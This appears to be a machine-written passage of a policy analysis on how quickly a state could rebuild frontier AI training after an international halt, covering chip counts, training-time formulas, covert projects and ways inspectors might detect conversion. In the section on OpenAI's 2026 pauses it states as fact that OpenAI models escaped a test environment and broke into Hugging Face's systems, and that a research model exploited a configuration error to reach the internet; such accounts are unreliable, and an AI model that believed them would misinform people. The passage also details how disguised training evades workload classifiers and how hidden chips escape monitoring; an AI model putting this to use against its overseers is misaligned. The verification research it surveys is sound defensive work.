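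An outside test found a clearer division between engineering and judgment. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, but a state repeating a known method needs engineering more than original research, so these systems may be more useful for a rebuild than for advancing the frontier. None of this evidence covers an AI system managing a frontier training run by itself, and a halt would erode the ability to diagnose a failing run more than any other skill.

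Scher and colleagues wrote that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI development much through inference alone. They added that if models could automate a substantial part of that development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. The 2026 figures suggest that models are now much closer to that level. Under their draft, companies may keep running existing models, which will be more capable the later a training limit begins. A state could therefore begin a rebuild with thousands of competent programming assistants that had lost no skill during the halt.

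Inspectors might notice a company using its models for forbidden research, since AI companies already monitor some requests for signs of biological weapons work. But Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is, and a government that controlled the company could presumably turn it off.

### New and rebuilt teams

Three recent cases give some idea of how long a new or reorganized team needs to train a strong model.

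| Team | Start | Model | Time | Main difference from a rebuild after a long halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | It hired people with recent experience at leading labs, but had to acquire most of its chips |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 17 months | It could draw on a steady flow of new research and on its parent company's AI clusters |
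| Meta | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | It reorganized a working company that already had chips, data and experienced engineers |

These times depend on what counts as a strong model. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, within eight months, but it was well behind the leaders. Grok 3 reached first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as leading American models in DeepSeek's own tests. The Meta case runs from the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs to the release of Muse Spark, the first model under its new head, Alexandr Wang (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). That is the time to a new model, not necessarily to the frontier. In 2026 jhallard wrote that Meta had hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't rejoined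 the leading American companies.

All three teams worked in an active field, where they could recruit people who had trained large models only months earlier. After a ten-year halt, every recruit's experience of frontier training would be at least ten years old. A rebuild would be easier in other ways, because the chips would already be in place, the team would know that its target was achievable, and it could study the old frontier models. A company that had kept its team together through a short halt would start in a better position than any of the three. The cases are also biased towards success, since teams that spent heavily and gave up don't appear in the table.

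In a similar case from nuclear history, the Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's written work but only a few people who had designed a bomb. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and so did its first hydrogen bomb in 1954. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Part of the delay came from Livermore's decision not to copy Los Alamos's designs. A state rebuilding frontier AI would do well to start with the most conventional model it could.

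### Would the staff cooperate?

A government can commandeer chip time far more easily than researchers' effort. In jhallard's view, it could replace a company's leadership but could not force researchers to stay or work hard. Many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave, and some chose their employer because of strong views about how companies should develop AI. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers there can easily move to a competitor.

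The essay imagines what would happen if the government forced Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Employees work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves. The company delivers the new model, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave within a month, and others have to spend time learning their work. The scenario is invented, though by someone with inside experience, so the doubling is not a measurement. Officials would still find such delays hard to deal with, because they could seldom tell deliberate delay from an honest technical difficulty.

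Many researchers at American companies depend on visas, which would give the government some leverage over them. jhallard expects officials could speed up renewals for people at favored companies and delay them for others. AI systems would also weaken the researchers' position. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but it would become more like an ordinary defense contractor if its research were largely automated and 15 executives ran it.

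Engineers' willingness to help would also depend on the reason for the rebuild. If an agreement collapsed and a rival was known to be training a frontier model, many would probably help without coercion, as physicists did at Los Alamos during the Second World War, though some of those physicists left after Hiroshima. A covert rebuild would be much harder to staff, because recruits would be breaking an agreement that their own government had justified as protection against human extinction, and any one of them could expose the project. Scher and colleagues propose giving informants and their families asylum and cancelling any contract that forbids them to speak.

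### Measures aimed at people

The draft agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose models substantially more capable or cheaper to train, and research into methods for training them outside monitored sites. An international office would permit some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. Member states could not fund, publish or teach banned research.

The ban on teaching would erode the mobilization base most, because it would stop experienced people from training successors. It would also be hard to define, since a university course on keeping a large training run stable could help build medical AI as well as a forbidden model. Researchers at the institute behind the draft admit they don't yet have a workable definition of restricted research. American courts might object too. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the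 hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether information can be secret from the moment a private citizen produces it.

Limits on chips can't replace these rules. Early research suggests that developers tested about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less than 10^22 FLOP, which is below the draft's reporting threshold. Small teams could therefore keep much of their research skill without a registered cluster, though not their experience with large training runs.

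Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials check compliance by interviewing former frontier researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk companies. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. An auditor in an AI company would see far more trade secrets than a reactor inspector does, and companies would resist having one from a rival country. Two large governments could track a few hundred people, but tracking everyone who attends the main AI conferences would mean watching 70,000, most of whom have never worked on a frontier model.

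Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Paying 500 AI researchers $2 million a year each would cost $1 billion, which is small compared with the price of the chips, though some of them already earn far more. The new work would be difficult to choose. Researchers would probably prefer jobs training models for medicine or robotics, but those jobs would keep them ready for a rebuild. Moving them into unrelated fields would erode their skills faster, but waste their talent and perhaps leave them resentful enough to join a covert project.

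Limits on experts' movement would mainly stop know-how from spreading to new countries. American export law already requires a license before a company shares certain controlled technology with a foreign citizen, even inside the United States. Such rules would not reduce the expertise of a country that already has it, and a ban on leaving would keep experts available to their government while blocking the escape route the draft offers informants. Encouraging experts to emigrate would reduce their home country's expertise. In 1992 the United States offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology. If it did the same for Chinese AI researchers during a halt, China would lose some of its capacity to rebuild and the United States would gain it. Beijing would be unlikely to accept this as a neutral safety measure.

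## Estimating how long a rebuild would take

A state that has the chips, the network and the team still has to wait for the training run to finish. The length of the run is the easiest part of a rebuild to calculate, and with enough chips the run is short. Most of the delay comes from the work before and after it, so an estimate that covers only the run can be too low by a factor of ten or more.

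### The training run

computing time = training FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization × multi-site efficiency)

Training FLOP covers the whole final run, including any reinforcement learning after pretraining. The number of chips is the number of H100-equivalents used in the run at the same time, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of that peak speed the run achieves. Multi-site efficiency accounts for the loss from training across separate sites. It is 1 for a single site, about 0.94 in the earlier example of four large sites, and as low as 0.15 in Rahman's simulations of many small ones.

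The reference case is a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the one that produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. In this case, the state uses one million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization and loses nothing by dividing the work between sites.

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 1 = 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^20) = 1.25 million seconds, or 14.5 days

| H100-equivalents | Time for the run | Comparison |
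|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 days | About a twentieth of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 |
| 500,000 | 29 days | High guess for chips that escape monitoring |
| 250,000 | 58 days | Roughly the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra |
| 100,000 | 145 days | |
| 10,000 | 4 years | Low guess for chips that escape monitoring |

The Astra comparison comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's largest training run so far used more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, these were Grace Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. The million-chip case is therefore about four times the size of that run. It may not be hypothetical for long, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans to bring 400,000 of these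 chips online, equivalent to about a million H100s.

The formula gives sensible results for past runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on about 16,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, that should take 69 days, and the actual run took about two months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the same utilization, those figures imply 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the reference case near the top of the range.

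AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, also uses 40 percent utilization as its standard assumption. A hurried team may not reach that level. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. At 15 percent, the million-chip run would take 39 days.

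Training time also stops falling in proportion to the number of chips once a run is large enough. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that each added chip increases the data that must move every second, both within chips and between them. Hardware failures also become more frequent. Rahman notes that Meta recorded 419 in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a million H100s would have a failure every three minutes. The team would need methods that let training continue through failures, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which researchers have tested at this scale only in simulation.

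### Chips that might escape monitoring

A state that leaves an agreement openly can use its commercial AI chips, but a covert project may have only the chips that inspectors missed. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's draft agreement. Owners might hide chips before the agreement took effect, or buy gaming chips and modify them for AI, though the researcher thinks inspectors would easily notice the second method.

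The researcher stresses that nobody knows the real number and offers no calculation for the range. Even so, the range shows how much the rebuild time depends on good monitoring. A state with 500,000 chips could finish the reference run in a month, while one with 10,000 would need four years and would have to hide a site about as large as the smallest one that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find.

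The high guess is 2.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. It might be too low, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips in China alone is higher. Many of those chips presumably run in ordinary Chinese data centers, where inspectors could find them under an agreement. But China would start with a lot of hardware missing from the sellers' records.

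The number of unmonitored chips should fall as chips wear out and inspectors keep looking for them. The MIRI researcher knows of no good estimate of how fast chips wear out. At Meta's failure rate, a four-year run on 10,000 chips would suffer about 7,000 hardware failures. Technicians could repair many of them, but the project would also need spare parts from a market that inspectors were watching.

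### The longest run worth starting

A four-year training run would be foolish today, because someone who started two years later with better chips and methods would finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the computation a dollar buys grows at a rate of g per year. If the developer buys chips at time S and trains until the deadline T, the total computation is:

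F = H(S) × (T − S), where H(S) = H_0 × e^(gS)

H(S) is the computation per dollar, per year of use, from chips bought at time S. Waiting increases H(S) but leaves less time to train. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length:

T − S = 1/g

Delaying a run of L months by one month loses 1/L of the training time and gains one month's progress in chips. The developer should wait only if the gain is larger than the loss.

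When several things improve at once, their growth rates add up. With the 2022 figures, better hardware alone gave a limit of 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms reduced it to 1.2 years, and adding rising budgets as well reduced it to 6.5 months. A later update by Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The update assumes faster algorithmic progress (threefold a year) but leaves out rising budgets, because developers can add new chips during a run.

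A training limit would slow this progress, which makes g smaller and the longest sensible run longer. Rahman's maximum run length therefore rises from 4.5 months at today's growth rates to 740 days under the draft agreement, assuming hardware improves by only 6 percent a year, algorithms improve by 50 percent and budgets grow by 3 percent. If algorithms stopped improving while hardware and budgets kept growing at those rates, the maximum would be more than 11 years. With no progress at all there would be no maximum, since starting later would bring no advantage.

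So a halt makes small covert projects more worthwhile. In 4.5 months, 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform only 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. In 740 days they can perform 2.6 × 10^26, half of the reference run. However, Rahman points out that the chance of discovery accumulates as a project continues, because there are more inspections and more opportunities for someone to inform on it.

The model describes a possible limit on the length of training runs better than it describes how developers choose that length. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that past runs fit all of the model's limits except the shortest. But the data don't support the model's account of how researchers decide, and two of its assumptions are false. A reply published with the post acknowledges that developers mostly weigh the gains from more training against the attention and market share they lose by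 releasing late. The reply still argues that a limit of about a year should roughly hold while progress stays fast. A government rebuilding in a crisis would care more about its rivals' schedule than about computation per dollar, so it would probably stop training well before the limit.

### Research before the final run

The reference run produces a model only if the team already knows what to run. Developers usually spend far more chip time finding this out than on the final run. They try ideas on small models, generate synthetic data, and train some models they never release.

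Denain and Wu estimated what share of research and development spending went to final training runs at three companies. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026. They then estimated how many operations it took to train each released model, converted these into chip-hours, and multiplied by an assumed rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Since companies pay for research some months before a release, Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with models released one quarter later. The figure for OpenAI, the third company, comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on reports of financial documents that OpenAI had shown investors.

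| Company | Research and development compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Reference run plus research, on one million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 151 days |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 118 days |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 64 days |

(The last column divides 14.5 days by each company's share.)

A round tenfold allowance turns 14.5 days into 145. These shares measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments probably get fewer operations out of each chip-hour because researchers wait between runs and fix bugs. Spending is more useful for estimating time because a rental bill reflects the hours that chips were occupied, which is what a government needs to know.

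The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers its share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. The estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending included projections for the last quarter.

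More recent evidence doesn't settle the question. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, but the filing doesn't separate final runs from the rest. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company would use about a fifth of its total compute for training runs and another fifth for outside customers. Excluding the customers' share, training runs would use about a quarter of the company's compute, close to MiniMax's share.

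Much of this research goes into dead ends and ideas for later models, which a rebuilding state could skip if its team had the old code and logs. Denain and Wu looked for a similar effect among companies that follow the leaders and can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A team that had lost its experienced members, or had to move old code to a new type of chip, might need more experiments than a follower would.

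More chips don't always speed up this part. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they need the results of one round to plan the next. The 145-day estimate is based on all million chips doing useful work throughout.

### Saved weights and better algorithms

The formula so far assumes that the state starts from nothing with the methods of 2025. Two more parameters correct this, and a third adds the research:

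computing time = m × (1 − w) × training FLOP / (a × number of chips × peak speed × utilization × multi-site efficiency)

- m is the total chip time, including research, as a multiple of the final run. It is 10 with the tenfold allowance.
- w is the share of the computation that the state can skip because it has saved weights. It is 0 if the state begins with an untrained model.
- a is the gain from better algorithms since the reference date. If new methods need a third of the computation for the same result, a is 3.

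Saved weights can greatly shorten a rebuild. A state that has them and only wants the last frontier model back doesn't have to train anything. If it adds reinforcement learning that takes a tenth as much computation as a full new run, w is 0.9 and the million-chip run takes a day and a half. For a model that needs new pretraining, w is close to 0.

The gain from algorithms depends on how well an agreement restricts research. At the recent pace of threefold a year, two years of progress would cut the reference run from 14.5 days to 1.6. Rahman's assumption of 50 percent a year under the draft agreement gives a 2.25-fold gain after two years and about a 58-fold gain after ten. After those ten years, a project with 10,000 hidden chips could do the equivalent of the reference run in 25 days, compared with four years today.

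The MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that algorithms would improve at a third of the current rate without the top 500 researchers, which works out at about 44 percent a year. The two figures are close, but both come from the same institute and neither is a measurement. A new method is also hard to confirm until someone tries it at scale, and the draft's list of approved techniques would prevent that in monitored runs. A state might therefore end a long halt with many promising ideas tested only on small models, so a higher value of a would probably come with a higher value of m.

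FLOP is an imperfect measure of the target for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a newer, more capable model that needed a smaller training run than its predecessor. One million H100-equivalents would finish a run of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate Rahman uses for GPT-5, in two days.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has stopped and restarted training twice in recent months. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and improve monitoring. Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls, while some large reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold. The company restarted its large frontier run on August 28.

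The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying both reinforcement learning and internal inference restarted that day.

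Both pauses lasted as long as the security work required. OpenAI has not said how long the technical restart took once managers approved it, but the dates suggest it was probably short. A company with an intact program can evidently resume frontier training within days of deciding to do so.

A government can learn very little from that about a halt of several years, because almost nothing had time to decay. The chips stayed in their training clusters, the weights and data were at hand, and the engineers had run the same systems a few weeks earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued while the largest runs were on hold. The company also resumed reinforcement learning on models it already had, which is easier than starting a new pretraining run. The pauses are good evidence only about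 the fastest case, an open rebuild soon after a short halt.

### Low, central and high timelines

A full estimate adds the steps that the formula leaves out. Someone has to decide and issue orders, prepare the chips, run experiments, train the model, add reinforcement learning, and test the result. The estimates below use these inputs:

| Case | H100-equivalents | Utilization | Multi-site efficiency | Total chip time as a multiple of the final run (m) |
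|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, low | 1,000,000 | 40% | 1 | 2 |
| Open, central | 1,000,000 | 40% | 1 | 5 |
| Open, high | 500,000 | 25% | 1 | 10 |
| Covert, low | 500,000 | 40% | 0.9 | 2 |
| Covert, central | 100,000 | 40% | 0.6 | 5 |
| Covert, high | 10,000 | 40% | 1 | 10 |

In all six cases, the target is the reference run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with no saved weights and no better algorithms. The covert cases include only chips that escaped monitoring. A state that secretly diverted chips in declared data centers would have more computing power, but would have to deceive the inspectors there.

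The low cases assume a short halt and a team that mostly repeats a known recipe. The central cases assume a halt of a few years and a research allowance close to MiniMax's. The high cases assume that most of the experienced staff have gone and that the team needs as much research as OpenAI did in 2024.

| Step (weeks) | Open, low | Open, central | Open, high | Covert, low | Covert, central | Covert, high |
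|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, orders and recruitment | 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Conversion | 2 | 12 | 26 | 8 | 26 | 26 |
| Experiments | 2 | 8 | 60 | 5 | 138 | 1,860 |
| Final run | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 34 | 207 |
| Extra time for reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 124 |
| Testing and repairs | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 36 | 125 | 28 | 226 | 2,237 |
| Approximate total | 2 months | 8 months | 2.4 years | 6 months | 4.3 years | 43 years |

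The formula gives the times for experiments and the final run. The conversion times come from the earlier estimate of a few weeks for a site with a good network and months for one that needs rewiring. The times for decisions and testing are judgments that aren't based on measurements.

Reinforcement learning has its own row because it runs at much lower utilization than pretraining. If it accounts for a fifth of the operations and the chips reach 10 percent of peak speed, it adds about nine days to the reference run on a million chips, or about 12 weeks on 100,000. The open and low covert cases add some time for writing tasks and fixing the programs that score them.

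A real project would overlap some steps. Researchers could start small experiments on the first converted chips while technicians wired the rest, which might shorten the central open case by a month or more. A government in a hurry could also cut testing short and accept a less reliable model. But the table includes no time for a failed final run, and a team that has lost its experience may well have one.

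In the central open case, the final run takes two of the 36 weeks. The high open case takes 29 months, somewhat longer than xAI's team of recent practitioners took to get from the company's founding to Grok 3.

In the covert high case, a state with 10,000 hidden chips and an inexperienced team can't rebuild frontier AI at this scale. It would have to choose a smaller target or wait for better methods.

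### The inputs that matter most

The next table shows the two central cases with one input changed at a time. Only the experiments and the final run are recalculated, except in the row for conversion.

| Input | Range tried | Open, central (36 weeks) | Covert, central (226 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | Open: 3 million to 300,000; covert: 500,000 to 10,000 | 29 to 60 | 88 to 1,776 |
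| Training FLOP | 6.6 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^27 | 27 to 78 | 77 to 915 |
| Research allowance (m) | 2 to 10 | 30 to 47 | 123 to 398 |
| Utilization | 50% to 15% | 34 to 54 | 192 to 513 |
| Multi-site efficiency | Open: 1 to 0.9; covert: 0.9 to 0.3 | 36 to 37 | 169 to 398 |
| Saved weights (w) | 0.9 instead of 0 | 27 | 71 |
| Better algorithms (a) | 3 instead of 1 | 29 | 111 |
| Conversion | Open: 2 to 26 weeks; covert: 8 to 52 weeks | 26 to 50 | 208 to 252 |

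In the central case, an open rebuild takes at least about 26 weeks however fast the chips are, because the other steps take that long. Tripling the fleet to 3 million chips saves only seven weeks. Having clusters that need little conversion saves ten weeks, so a rival estimating a country's rebuild time would learn a good deal from the state of its networks. However, having only 300,000 chips instead of a million makes the rebuild almost six months longer.

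The number of chips affects the length of a covert rebuild far more than anything else. The rebuild would take 20 months at the high end of the MIRI researcher's guess about chip numbers and 34 years at the low end. Saved weights are the next most important thing a state could arrange in advance, because keeping them is legal under the draft and they would shorten the central covert rebuild from over four years to about 16 months.

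The choice of target has an effect of similar size. A covert team that settled for a run the size of GPT-5's could finish in about a year and a half, though the resulting model would hardly count as frontier AI if the halt began in late 2026. If governments let the frontier advance before they agreed on a limit, a rebuild would have to match a larger run. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year, and a run five times the size of the reference case would take the central open project 78 weeks with the same chips. The stock of chips has also grown, by a factor of about two and a half a year, which would offset part of the increase for an open rebuild. A covert project would benefit only if its hidden stock grew too.

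## Signs that commercial capacity is being converted

Other governments can use the time a rebuild takes only if they notice the rebuild early. Evidence about the first signs comes from the steps conversion requires, small technical tests, and proposals for monitoring future agreements.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centers. Governments could use five of them without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. The other five require access for inspectors or special features in the chips.

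*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Any one of them, if fully implemented, should be enough to verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Existing chips may not be secure enough |
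| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and similar signals, and secure computers rerun parts of the declared work | Nobody has solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
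| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own means | Other countries can't easily check it |

The first three layers need much more research, while governments could start using the other three fairly soon. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, suppliers' records, financial audits and simple workload classification as supplements because none of them could verify an agreement alone. Most signs of conversion fall into this group.

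### Power, cooling and traffic

In ordinary pretraining, the chips' power use falls each time they pause together to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a data center where this happens about once a second and power falls by roughly 30 percent of its peak, though very large runs may have a slower cycle. The 24,576 H100s in the earlier example site draw up to 17 megawatts, so they would produce a regular swing of about 5 megawatts. Inference doesn't produce this regular swing, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

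Inspectors could record the power swing with a meter on the site's supply cable. The grid operator might notice it too, since swings this large are already an engineering problem. But the swing appears only near the end of conversion, when the site's operator starts large test jobs. Cooling work can come weeks earlier if the site's operator has to pack chips more densely. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites could identify specialized cooling units and that infrared images could show the heat from a large site.

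Innocent events can produce the same signs. A permitted training run for a medical model has the same power cycle, and so do some jobs that involve no training. A product launch can fill a half-empty data center within days, and a heat wave makes every cooling system work harder. Total electricity use is an even weaker guide to how much computing a site has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers calculate that, in the worst case, a power record can't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity.

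Traffic between sites can be more revealing. At 5 percent utilization, the example site could serve a 70-billion-parameter model at about 9 million tokens a second, or only 0.3 gigabits of text per second. If it joined three similar sites to train a trillion-parameter model, it would send about 53 gigabits per second for a month. Network carriers could observe this traffic, and perhaps foreign intelligence services could too. Backups, video services and customers moving their data also produce heavy traffic, but many of these transfers are short. For example, copying a finished trillion-parameter model to another site at 53 gigabits per second would take about five minutes.

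Traffic between servers inside a building is much heavier, but only the operator or an inspector with a network tap can measure it. Like the power swing, it becomes detectable when the first large test jobs start.

### Purchases, prices and contracts

A site that lacks a training network has to order switches, optical modules (which turn electrical signals into light for fiber cables) and perhaps faster storage. Suppliers learn of the order first, then banks and customs agencies. If delivery is slow, the order could come months before training starts.

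Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing imports with the known needs of a region's declared data centers, and requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. They cite Blue Lantern, a U.S. State Department program that checks the buyers and users of exported defense equipment before and after shipment. But companies also buy fast networks to serve larger models, and may stockpile parts when they expect a shortage. An order for switches is stronger evidence of conversion if the buyer isn't adding chips, because the switches must then be for machines it already has.

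Prices are public but are a much less specific sign of conversion. Converting the example site would take about 0.15 percent of the world's operating chips off the market, too few to visibly affect the price. Converting one million H100-equivalents would take 6 percent, and converting half of the American stock would take 36 percent. Even then, ordinary demand could explain a price rise, as it did in 2026.

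If an operator moved chips away from inference, customers would immediately notice slower answers or tighter usage limits, so this sign would appear before training began. Like prices, it is ambiguous, because a successful product launch or a chip shortage could have the same effects. Anthropic's limits on Claude in 2026, for example, had an innocent cause.

Cancelled contracts are easier to connect to a particular site. A tenant entitled to 90 days' notice, as in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, would have more warning than the fastest rebuild estimated earlier would take. A government order could shorten the notice period, but the tenant would still know it had lost its chips. One cancellation might result from a price dispute or a planned upgrade, but if several unrelated tenants lose space in the same building in the same week, other governments have good reason to ask why.

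### Staff, publications and insiders

Recruitment can begin before anyone converts any equipment. If many specialists in large training runs leave product teams for the same unnamed project, their former coworkers and any auditors inside the company will notice. Ordinary reorganizations look similar, though, as when Meta created its new laboratory in 2025.

When researchers stop publishing on a subject, that can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This sign would be less useful for AI, since companies already keep many of their results secret from competitors. It might be almost useless under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which bans publication of restricted research, because a lack of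 papers would then be normal everywhere.

Insiders can report a conversion at any stage, even before a site shows any physical sign. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If a known cluster is secretly converted, the people who might know include the researchers, the officials who gave the order and the cluster's managers. For an unregistered site, they also include builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and finance and legal staff.

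A cooperative program would make reporting easier. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office controlled by the inspectors. Because many employees would go, a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informant. Employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they know from their own work, so someone might expose a false declaration without having seen the whole project.

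Financial rewards for whistleblowers have worked elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' money. The company paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. But rewards may attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that investigators can confirm independently. Honest reports can also be wrong, for example if an engineer mistakes a licensed medical project for a forbidden one.

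It is unclear how well whistleblowing would work against a determined state, and Rahman ranks it low among countermeasures in that case. Automation may also reduce the number of researchers who know about a project. Even so, Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective because these methods have strong precedent and can be used to check many kinds of claims.

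### Can software recognize training?

Inspectors could watch only a few sites if they had to interpret every power record themselves. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other programs on nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight chips. They trained a classifier on some of the runs and tested it on others.

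Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it recognized that disguise every time, but it did much worse against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version worked. All the results assume that the owner of the chips can't falsify the readings, and today's chips lack the security features needed to prevent that.

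An external sensor avoids that assumption. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They also recorded four disguises, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method. His software learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, with a median delay of three seconds. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 and a model of only 168 million parameters, so it was far from frontier scale. Inspectors using this method must first record every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on 99.97 percent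 of the time the chip was idle. He also recommends checking the monitor with a job known to be training, since a faulty monitor may fail to raise an alarm.

| Test | Ordinary training detected | Errors on permitted work | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 98.9% | 3.06% of other work flagged | 43% to 87% for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | 94% to 100% | About 3% errors of all kinds | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48% to 88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
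| Kimpson, current probe | At least 99.9% | One alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site meter | At least 96% within five minutes | 1% of five-minute periods | At least 87% over a day for the strongest of eight disguises |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify chip activity from signals such as power if a state was trying to hide it. The 2026 results are more encouraging. With the strongest disguise in the simulation, small training experiments also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

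But the real measurements cover at most eight chips at a time, and the only test of a whole data center is a simulation. Distinguishing training from inference can also miss work that contributes to training, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data production consist largely of inference. This is one reason Baker and colleagues consider such classification a supplement.

### The false-alarm problem

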